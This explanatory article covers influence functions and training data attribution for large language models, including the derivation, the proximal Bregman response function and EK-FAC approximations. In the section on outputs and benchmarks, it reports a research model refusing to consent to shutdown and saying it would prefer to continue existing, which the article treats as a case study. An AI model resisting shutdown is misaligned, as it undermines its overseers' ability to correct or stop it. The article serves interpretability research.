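# Influence functions and how large language models generalise from training data

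## What influence functions ask about a trained language model

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. For a large language model, the method scores each training text by its effect on one particular output. Researchers use these scores to study generalisation, in which a model produces an output by drawing on training texts that share the output's meaning, procedure or structure but do not contain the output itself. Influence functions are one method of training data attribution, which links a model's behaviour to the training examples behind it.

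A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which run to billions in the models discussed here. Training sets those numbers. At each position in a training text the model gives some probability to the token that really does come next, and the loss is the penalty for giving it too little. For a text $z$ of $T$ tokens and parameters $\theta$, the loss is

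$$\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of texts and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A document therefore leaves a very large number of tiny adjustments in the model, added to those from every other document, rather than a labelled copy of itself.

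The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. An event with a probability of 1/e, about 37%, carries one nat of information, and a 1-in-1,000 event carries 6.9. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A twenty-token reply in which each token has a probability of one half has a log-probability of −13.9.

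A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token over an enormous general corpus. Fine-tuning then continues training on much smaller, selected data, such as example conversations, and turns the model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. The pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages, and building the base model took more than 90% of the computing.

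### The counterfactual question

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had been left out. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead asked what would change if a given text were added. For small changes, the two effects have the same size and opposite signs, so the choice between them matters little.

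The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to delete the document, retrain from the start and compare the two models. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. In 2017, Koh and Liang called retraining once per example "prohibitively slow". The Olmo 3 mix holds 3.87 billion documents. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole run, including fine-tuning, at about $2.75 million. Retraining once per document would take that cluster roughly 500 million years. The results would also be noisy, because chance differences between training runs change the model too. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues list this sensitivity among the reasons to doubt the leave-one-out effect even as an ideal.

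Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation on the trained model. They estimate how the parameters would shift if the weight of one training text changed very slightly, and then how that shift would affect the output. The calculation requires a gradient for every text under consideration, and it relies on assumptions that real networks usually violate.

### Why outputs and benchmarks do not settle the matter

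Grosse and colleagues studied a reply from a research assistant model at Anthropic. A user had told the model that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The model refused, adding that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning." It may have stitched together nearly identical lines from science fiction in its training data, or it may have learned from thousands of stories without robots how characters talk when they face death. Either process could produce the same sentence, and further samples would be just as ambiguous. Grosse and colleagues point out that any single output fits many explanations, from plain memorisation to creative problem solving.

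The standard remedy for this in machine learning is to test a model on examples that were not used in training. If it does well on them, it cannot be reciting. This requires keeping the test examples out of the training data, which *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) argues is no longer realistic with a corpus of trillions of tokens. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to repair, is a recent example of the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for traces of the test. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or details of the problem text word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for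 one task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Developers filter test items out of their training data, mostly by looking for shared strings of characters or words. This misses reworded versions of the same problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the Olmo 3 data for such equivalents. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they had confirmed.

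If the training corpus is open, one can also search it for the words of an output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that matches verbatim spans of a model's response against all 3.2 billion documents in its training data. This is a good way to find quotations, but a match shows only that the words occur in the corpus. It doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently without that document. The search also misses documents that the model learned from but that share no phrase with the response.

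### What memorisation and generalisation predict

If a model produces an answer by copying, the answer must have been in the training data, and the text that contained it should have far more influence on the output than any other. Memorisation therefore predicts that a few documents containing the answer or a near copy of it will dominate, with a different few for the next question. Generalisation predicts that a great many texts will each contribute a little, that they will resemble the output in theme or method without containing it, and that the same texts will turn up again for other questions of the same kind. Ruis and colleagues set out this contrast for reasoning. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) draws a similar one for responses in general. If the model is splicing together training text, the most influential passages should be nearly identical to the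 output, and if it is using higher-level concepts, they should be related in theme.

The queries that Ruis and colleagues used include one about the height of the world's tallest mountain and one about the value of (7 − 4) × 7. A page that gives the height of Everest helps with the first question and with hardly any other. To answer the second from memory, a model would need to have seen those numbers, or at least the intermediate steps, in training. A model that has learned the procedure could draw on worked arithmetic with any numbers, and the same pages should then score about as high for (6 − 2) × 5. This overlap between queries is probably the most useful sign that a model has learned a procedure, because it does not depend on judging whether two texts are related.

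A flat distribution of scores does not prove generalisation, though, because the training data may contain many copies of the same text. When Ettinger and colleagues cleaned the web crawl behind Olmo 3, they discarded 67% of the documents at one step as exact copies of others. If a corpus keeps ten thousand copies of a famous speech, a model may well memorise it, yet deleting one copy would change almost nothing, so each copy would get a small score. The distribution would look flat even though the behaviour was pure memorisation, so somebody has to read the texts to tell memorisation from generalisation.

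Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a text can earn a high influence score through a feature that merely accompanies the one under study. A document that ranks high for the statement that Warsaw is the capital of Poland might state that fact, or it might only mention Poland often or contain many sentences of the form "X is the capital of Y".

Some cases fit neither description. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by just as much on the half left out of the fine-tuning, so the model was not repeating stored answers. Accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a benchmark they chose for its similarity to MuSR, though this is a weak control because the model was already near chance on it. They call the result shallow generalisation, because what the model learned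 carried over to new items of the same benchmark and apparently no further. A single reply can also be a mixture, such as when a date comes from a handful of pages but the structure of the sentence containing it comes from millions.

### How to read a score

Each score belongs to a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion. The score estimates how a training text affects the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. For example, the prompt might be "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". A training text doesn't score higher for making the prompt itself more probable.

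In Grosse and colleagues' convention, a score of 1 means that adding one copy of the text to the training set would raise the completion's log-probability by 1 nat, which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. A score of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.1, and a score of −1 divides it by about 2.7.

Whether 1 is a large score depends on how improbable the completion is. If the model gives a certain reply one time in 1,000, a text with a score of 1 would raise that to about one time in 370, a large proportional gain that still leaves the reply very rare. Grosse and colleagues use this comparison to judge whether a few texts could account for an output. The twenty-token reply described earlier carries 13.9 nats. If no text scored above 0.1, it would take at least 139 texts to account for the whole reply, assuming their effects simply add up. This is only a rough guide, because a score measures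 what one more copy of a text would do to a model that has already finished learning, and that effect can be very small, as it was for the speech with ten thousand copies.

Longer completions usually contain more nats of information, so raw scores for a two-word answer and a page of working are hard to compare. Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the information content of its completion, which gives influence per nat. Sindlinger and colleagues scale the gradients to unit length so that a few outliers cannot dominate. Their scores are therefore similarities, which are useful for ranking texts but can't be read in nats or used to estimate how much a probability would change. Koh and Liang measured the effect on the loss instead of the log-probability, which reverses the sign.

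A text can also make the right answer somewhat more probable without changing which answer the model gives. Ruis and colleagues were interested in accuracy but had to use the loss on the completion instead, because the calculation requires a quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters.

### From robust statistics to large models

Influence functions date back to Hampel (1974), *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, which studied the first derivative of an estimator (a rule, such as taking an average, that turns data into an estimate) to examine its robustness to small disturbances. The practical worry, according to the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, was that particular data points might have an outsized effect on an analysis. Koh and Liang brought the method into deep learning in 2017, and showed on linear models and convolutional neural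 networks (a type common in image recognition) that it could help people understand a model's behaviour, debug models and find errors in datasets. The calculation involves inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters, which limited the method to smaller models for some years. Before 2023, the largest were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues found an approximation that needs much less computation and applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the largest models, the most influential texts tended to be more abstractly related to the output than in small ones.

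Influence functions take a top-down approach, starting from something a large model does and working back to the training data. Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up and tries to reverse-engineer a network's circuits, the groups of units that together carry out an identifiable operation. One early discovery was the induction head, a mechanism for copying. Unlike influence scores, circuits can explain how a computation works, but in 2023 most of this research dealt with small or simplified networks rather than complex behaviours such as a refusal to be shut down. Interpretability research has since reached larger models; Ruis and colleagues cite work that extracted interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

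Researchers can apply influence functions to the refusal straight away, but the result is a list of texts. If a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert ranks near the top, its score does not show what the model learned from it. The talk suggests combining the two methods by checking which parameters and units the influential texts would change, then looking for the circuits that contain those units.

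## The mathematics, and what a score measures in a real network

The calculation starts from the quantity that training tries to minimise. For $N$ training texts $z_1,\dots,z_N$, this is the average loss

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)$$

We assume for now that training finds the unique parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $J$. Grosse and colleagues use a derivation that gives one text $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, which changes the objective to $J(\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$. Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ adds one copy of $z$ to the training set, and setting it to $-1/N$ removes one. Calculus can be applied because the weight varies smoothly, even though a text is either in the training set or not.

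### From a change in weight to a score

Each value of $\epsilon$ has its own best parameters. The function that links the two is the response function:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\big[J(\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\big]$$

Finding $\theta^*(1/N)$ exactly would mean retraining the model. The slope of the response function at $\epsilon=0$ is much easier to get. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

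$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0$$

The left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ changes, which means that its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. Taking that derivative and then setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

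Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\theta^*$, which describes the curvature of the loss in each direction. The step depends on the implicit function theorem. If $H$ has an inverse, the theorem guarantees that the minimum moves along a single smooth path as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero, so the slope exists.

What remains is to get from the parameters to the query. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes with $\epsilon$ is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by the slope just found. Multiplying by $1/N$, the weight of one copy, gives the score:

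$$\text{score}(z)=-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell_q(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

In the second form, $\ell_q=-f$ is the loss on the query, and the minus sign disappears. A positive score therefore still means that adding the text makes the completion more probable. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same sign convention but describes it in terms of removal, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence. Many papers drop the factor $1/N$, which does not change the ranking because it is the same for every text.

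### The mean of four numbers

A one-parameter model shows how close the estimate comes. Fitting its parameter $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the squared loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$ gives the mean, 3.

To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we start with the gradient of its loss at $\theta=3$, which is $3-6=-3$. The second derivative is 1 for every data point, so $H=1$ and the slope $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$ is 3. Removing one point of four corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/4$, so the estimated change is −0.75 and the estimated new fit is 2.25. The true new fit is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

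The gap arises because the true response function, $\theta^*(\epsilon)=(3+6\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, is a curve, and the formula follows its tangent at $\epsilon=0$. Along the tangent, removing the 6 and adding a second 6 have effects of the same size, −0.75 and +0.75, but the true effects are −1 and +0.6. Removing the 6 also removes its share of the loss's curvature, which the formula treats as fixed, so the parameter moves further than the formula predicts.

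For a mean of $N$ numbers, the estimated effect of removing one is always $(N-1)/N$ of the true effect. That is 75% for four numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. This first-order error shrinks as the data grow, provided the model does not grow too. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that the estimates are often imprecise when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Whether a language model falls into that range depends on what counts as an example. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has about eight parameters per document in its pretraining mix, but the mix has about 185 tokens per parameter.

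### Curvature and damping

In the example of the mean, the Hessian was the number 1. With more parameters, the Hessian can change which text scores highest. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. The gradient of the query's loss is (1, 1), the gradient of text A is (2, 0), and the gradient of text B is (0, 1). Without the factor $1/N$, the scores are as follows.

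| Method | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (no curvature) | 2 | 1 |
| Inverse Hessian | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 |
| Inverse Hessian with damping of 0.75 | 2 ÷ 4.75 = 0.42 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

Gradient similarity scores a text by how well its gradient aligns with the query's, and it ranks A first. Including the inverse Hessian ranks B first by a factor of eight. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. Moving the first parameter would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data, so one more copy of A barely moves it. The rest of the data hardly constrains the second parameter, so B can move it a long way.

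Koh and Liang saw the difference in a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap to some degree. With the Hessian, many of the training 7s were harmful. By the model's measure they were quite unlike the test image, and including them in training made the model less likely to classify that image as a 7.

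A text's score also depends on the size of its own gradient. In the same classifier, training points that the model predicted badly had more influence, so outliers could dominate. A text that a language model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero, so it will usually get a low score. This is another reason a passage the model can reproduce word for word may not stand out in a list of influential texts.

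Damping is a small positive number $\lambda$ added to every curvature. It has little effect on directions whose curvature is much larger than $\lambda$, but it treats flatter directions as if their curvature were about $\lambda$. In the example, damping of 0.75 raises the curvatures from 4 to 4.75 and from 0.25 to 1, which reduces B's lead from a factor of eight to about 2.4. At $\lambda=3.5$ the two texts score equally. Above that A leads again, and as $\lambda$ grows the ranking approaches that of plain gradient similarity, so a list of top texts partly depends on the choice of damping. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses a limit of this kind to isolate the effect of the curvature correction, and argues that the correction favours influence specific to a concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

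### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumed that the loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. All three assumptions hold for the mean of four numbers, but they can fail even in a network with two layers of one weight each.

Let the weights be $a$ and $b$, the output $ab$, and the target 1, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits the target perfectly, such as $a=b=1$ or $a=2$ with $b=\tfrac12$. At $a=b=1$ the curvature is 2 in the direction in which both weights grow together and 0 in the direction in which one grows as the other shrinks. Inverting the Hessian would require dividing by that zero.

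Large networks have many such flat directions. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, call the classical formula "theoretically ill-defined and practically unstable" for this reason. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the one a training run reaches depends on its starting point and the order of the data, so there is no single response function to differentiate.

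Curvature can also be negative. At $a=b=0$ the gradient of the two-weight network is zero, and the curvature in the direction in which both weights grow is −1, because moving that way lowers the loss. Negative curvature reverses the sign of a score. If B's direction in the earlier example had a curvature of −0.25, the formula would give B a score of −4, making a helpful text look harmful. Damping fixes this only if $\lambda$ is larger than the absolute value of the most negative curvature.

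Developers rarely train a network all the way to the minimum, because doing so takes more computing and can make the network fit its data too closely. If the gradient of $J$ is not zero at the final parameters, the equation that set it to zero does not hold.

Koh and Liang assumed a strictly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, but *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption is unnecessary. The paper differentiates through the training steps themselves and proves that the result approaches the influence formula in the long run, apart from a component along the flat directions. Among other conditions, the proof requires that the run settle in a local minimum and that the text's gradient not point along a flat direction, so it does not cover a model whose training stopped well short of a minimum. On a small task,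 predicting the strength of concrete, the two calculations had a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions.

### Five sources of error

By 2022 several studies had found that influence scores in neural networks were a poor match for the results of retraining, and one had called the method "fragile". In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that the scores are mostly accurate but measure something other than the effect of retraining. To show this, they split the difference between the scores and the retraining results into five parts.

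They trained a network, deleted one randomly chosen training example, and went from full retraining to the influence estimate in a series of calculations, changing one thing at each step. They repeated this for 20 deleted examples and measured how far each change moved the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distances for one of their models, a small two-layer Transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

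| Source of mismatch | What changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins at the finished model instead of the original random parameters | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty, equivalent to damping, discourages movement away from the finished parameters | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | The aim of keeping the model's present outputs replaces the aim of fitting the training data better | 61.7 |
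| Linearisation error | A straight-line approximation replaces the true response | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate algorithm replaces the exact solution of the linear equations | 3.3 |

The four numbers illustrate the non-convergence gap. Suppose training had stopped at 2.5, before reaching the mean of 3. Continuing without the 6 would move the fit to 2, a change of −0.5. Continuing with all four numbers would have raised it to 3, so the −0.5 combines +0.5 from longer training with −1 from removing the 6. The influence formula, applied at 2.5, gives −0.875, which is much closer to the effect of removing the 6 alone. Bae and colleagues consider the influence estimate arguably more useful than the retrained model when this gap causes the disagreement.

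In logistic regression, a simple model that meets all the assumptions, all five distances rounded to zero. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were generally the largest. Bae and colleagues call these "gaps" rather than "errors" because each is the difference between the answers to two legitimate questions. The other two distances, the linearisation and solver errors, are inaccuracies in the calculation itself, and they were small.

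In the image classifiers, the linearisation error was almost always thousands of times smaller than the proximity gap, but in the Transformer language model it was about a sixth of the gap. The straight-line approximation therefore did worst in the one network that resembles the models the method is now used on, and that network was tiny. In a separate test, Bae and colleagues found that wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, so the approximation may be more accurate in large models, but that test used an image classifier.

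More damping reduced the solver error, because it made the linear equations easier to solve accurately, and the linearisation error, because the parameters moved less, but it widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger fraction of the data sharply increased the linearisation error. Koh and Liang had already left open how to treat larger changes, such as the effect of a whole group of hospital patients, since the method depends on the model not changing too much.

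### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues gave a name to the question that the scores do answer. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) describes how a finished model changes when it is fitted a little more to one example while staying close to its present outputs and parameters. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum, and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the network's outputs on training input $x_i$. In a language model the outputs are the raw numbers that it turns into probabilities for the next token. For a text that gains weight, the function is

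$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Bae and colleagues write it for a text that loses weight, with a minus sign before $\epsilon$.

The sum over the training data penalises changes in what the model outputs. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which a curved function lies above its tangent. For outputs $u$ and present outputs $u^s$, it is

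$$D_i(u,u^s)=\mathcal{L}_i(u)-\mathcal{L}_i(u^s)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(u^s)^{\top}(u-u^s)$$

Subtracting the tangent removes any slope that remains because training was incomplete. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(u-t)^2$, the target $t$ cancels, leaving $\tfrac12(u-u^s)^2$. With the next-token prediction loss, the actual next token likewise cancels, leaving a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Bae and colleagues compare this to training on the same data with the model's own predictions as the labels.

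The term $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ pulls the model towards the chosen text. The remaining term penalises movement of the parameters and is the source of damping. Without damping, the parameters could move any distance along a flat direction without penalty. Bae and colleagues liken its effect to training the finished model for only a limited number of further steps, which limits how far the parameters can move.

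With $\epsilon=0$, both penalties are zero at the present parameters $\theta^s$ and cannot be negative anywhere, so $\theta^s$ is a minimum of the new objective, even though it was not a minimum of the training loss. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this fact to restart the derivation, because the implicit function theorem now applies at $\theta^s$. The remaining step is to find the curvature of the new objective.

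For any loss that depends on the parameters through the network's outputs, the second derivatives split into two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbf{J}^{\top}H_h\,\mathbf{J}+\sum_k\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta h_k$$

The matrix $\mathbf{J}$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter, and $H_h$ is the curvature of the loss as the outputs change. The sum over $k$ comes from the bending of the network itself, multiplied by the slope of the loss. A Bregman divergence has no slope at the present outputs, so that sum vanishes. Averaging the surviving part over the training data gives the Gauss-Newton Hessian, $G$. The parameter penalty contributes $\lambda$ in every direction, and the slope becomes

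$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^s)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The score has the same form as before, with $G+\lambda I$ in place of $H$ and $\theta^s$ in place of $\theta^*$. The usual loss for language models is convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative curvature, and any positive $\lambda$ then makes the inverse exist. In the two-weight network at $a=b=0$, the negative curvature came entirely from the bending of the product $ab$, and the Gauss-Newton Hessian there is simply zero.

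$G$ can be seen as a rough approximation to $H$ that treats the network as linear around its current parameters. *Steering by Influence* emphasises the other interpretation, in which the damped formula is the exact influence for the PBRF. Inverting $G+\lambda I$ for billions of parameters still requires an approximation such as EK-FAC, which builds a compact version of $G$ layer by layer.

Bae and colleagues checked that the estimates track the PBRF. For five image networks trained on handwritten digits, the predicted changes in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the changes under the PBRF, but −0.55 to 0.45 with those from full retraining. The rankings of the examples agreed less well than the sizes of the effects. For one network the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52, which matters to anyone who reads only the top of a ranked list.

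The PBRF can be useful even if the original question was about retraining, because many uses of influence functions never needed the exact leave-one-out effect, as Bae and colleagues point out. They gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images and measured each image's PBRF influence on the model's prediction for that same image. Inspecting the 20% of images with the highest influence would have found more than 80% of the wrong labels. The influence estimates were similarly useful. This is good evidence for finding faulty data. It is weaker evidence about generalisation, because a wrongly labelled image stands out against a model that is already trained, while an ability originates earlier in training.

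### Sensitivity near the final parameters

Grosse and colleagues test their scores against the PBRF but leave open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they care about. They expect it to miss nonlinear ones, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of how a model represents its inputs.

The two-weight network shows why. At $a=b=0$ the gradient is zero, because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero. Only changing both weights together improves the fit, and a first-order calculation at that point assigns that change no effect. Once both weights have reached 1, a small change to either one changes the product, so the formula can estimate how another text would adjust it, but not represent a different training run in which the weights never left zero. A circuit that spans several layers has the same problem, since the parts in one layer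 may be useless until the parts in another exist. If a group of texts caused such a circuit to start forming, scores computed at the end of training may not reflect that contribution at all.

The effect of a text can also change during training. Lee and colleagues trained a small two-layer linear network on a list of animals and plants and their features. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds. During the earlier stage, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow", since both are animals. Once the network was separating mammals from birds, "dog" hindered it from learning "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern over time. Removing examples for only a short period did the most damage when their measured influence was at its peak.

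For these measurements Lee and colleagues mainly used a method described in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). It avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling many parameter settings near the current ones and checking whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. They also applied it to language models, where the influence between tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters and repeated patterns, changed abruptly at known stages of training. The toy network is very simple, and handling delimiters is very different from reasoning, so it is unclear how often the influence of an ordinary document changes sign in a large model. But the result shows that a low or negative score at the end of training does not prove that a text never helped.

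Influence functions can reflect the use of a circuit once it exists. If a training text and a query rely on the same circuit, their gradients will tend to involve the same parameters, and this overlap can affect the score. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment on a Transformer trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap round, as on a clock), in which influence reflected which of two separate circuits each example used.

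So if pages of worked arithmetic score highly for the reasoning question about (7 − 4) × 7, that suggests the finished model uses the same procedure for both, and that more such pages would strengthen it. The model may have first learned the procedure from entirely different pages.

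## How the scores are computed for models with billions of parameters

The damped formula requires the inverse of the curvature matrix and a gradient for every candidate text. In a large model, both take too much computation to obtain directly. A model with $n$ parameters has a curvature matrix with $n^2$ entries, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion parameters, and inverting it takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. A single gradient is far quicker to compute, but a corpus contains billions of texts. Computing all their gradients takes about as much work as one full pass of training, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, say often costs more than $1 million for a large language model.

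The order of the multiplications saves some of this work. Instead of applying the inverse to each text's gradient, one can apply it once to the query's gradient,

$$v_q=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_q(\theta^s)$$

and then multiply $v_q$ by the gradient of each text in turn. A query then needs only one inverse-Hessian-vector product (the calculation of $v_q$), however many texts there are to score.

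### Inverting the curvature matrix

The usual way to compute $v_q$ before 2023 was an iterative method called LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm). Koh and Liang preferred it to other solvers because it can work on small batches of data. LiSSA never writes the curvature matrix down. It only needs the product of the matrix and a vector, which costs at least as much as a gradient. Starting from $r_0=v$, where $v$ is the query's gradient, it repeats

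$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}$$

with a fresh estimate of $G$ from a new batch at each step. If the step size $\alpha$ is small enough, $\alpha r_j$ settles close to $v_q$.

A single direction shows why this can be slow. With a gradient of 1, $\alpha=1$ and a damped curvature of 0.5, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards the correct answer, 1/0.5 = 2. If the damped curvature is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, and the sequence needs about 300 steps to come within 5% of it. The steepest directions limit the step size, so the flat ones take a long time to converge. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the calculation starts again for every new query. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, found that iterative methods gave no usable estimates in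 a practical amount of time.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method designed to speed up training, replaces the matrix with one that is easy to invert. It uses the structure of the gradients in any layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. For one token, the gradient of the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i d_j$, where $a_i$ is the value of input $i$ and $d_j$ is the gradient with respect to output $j$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but 2,000 numbers determine its gradient for that token.

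K-FAC then makes two assumptions. It treats the layers as independent, so the curvature matrix breaks up into one block per layer and all interactions between layers disappear. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are independent of the output gradients, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\otimes dd^{\top}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[dd^{\top}\big]=A\otimes S$$

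The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so the inverse can be applied to a gradient $V$, written as a matrix of the same shape as the weights, by computing $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$ without forming the large block.

For the layer with a million weights, the exact block would have 10¹² entries and take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. K-FAC stores $A$ and $S$, which have a million entries each and take up 8 megabytes in total. Inverting the exact block would take about 10¹⁸ operations, compared with about 2 × 10⁹ for the two small matrices. The inversion has to be done only once per model, because every query uses the same factors.

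The gradients $d$ in these averages must be computed using next tokens sampled from the model, not the actual next tokens in the training text, because only the sampled version equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Using the actual tokens gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which is generally a worse approximation.

### The eigenvalue correction

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. For example, a layer might have a single weight and two equally common tokens, one with $a=1$ and $d=3$, the other with $a=3$ and $d=1$. The gradient is 3 for both, so the true curvature is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$, which is 5, by the average of $d^2$, also 5, and gets 25. Without damping, this error would make the weight's contribution to every score almost three times too small.

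EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them. It first finds the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the perpendicular directions along which each matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector. Pairing each eigenvector of $A$ with each eigenvector of $S$ gives as many combined directions as the layer has weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each combined direction as the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC instead makes another pass over data to measure the average squared gradient in that direction. In the example with one weight, this gives the correct value of 9.

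With $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ for the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ for the table of measured curvatures, the calculation for one layer is

$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}V\;\approx\;Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^{\top}\,V\,Q_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^{\top}$$

where the division is entry by entry. It rotates the query's gradient into the new directions, divides each component by its damped curvature and rotates the result back. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature there.

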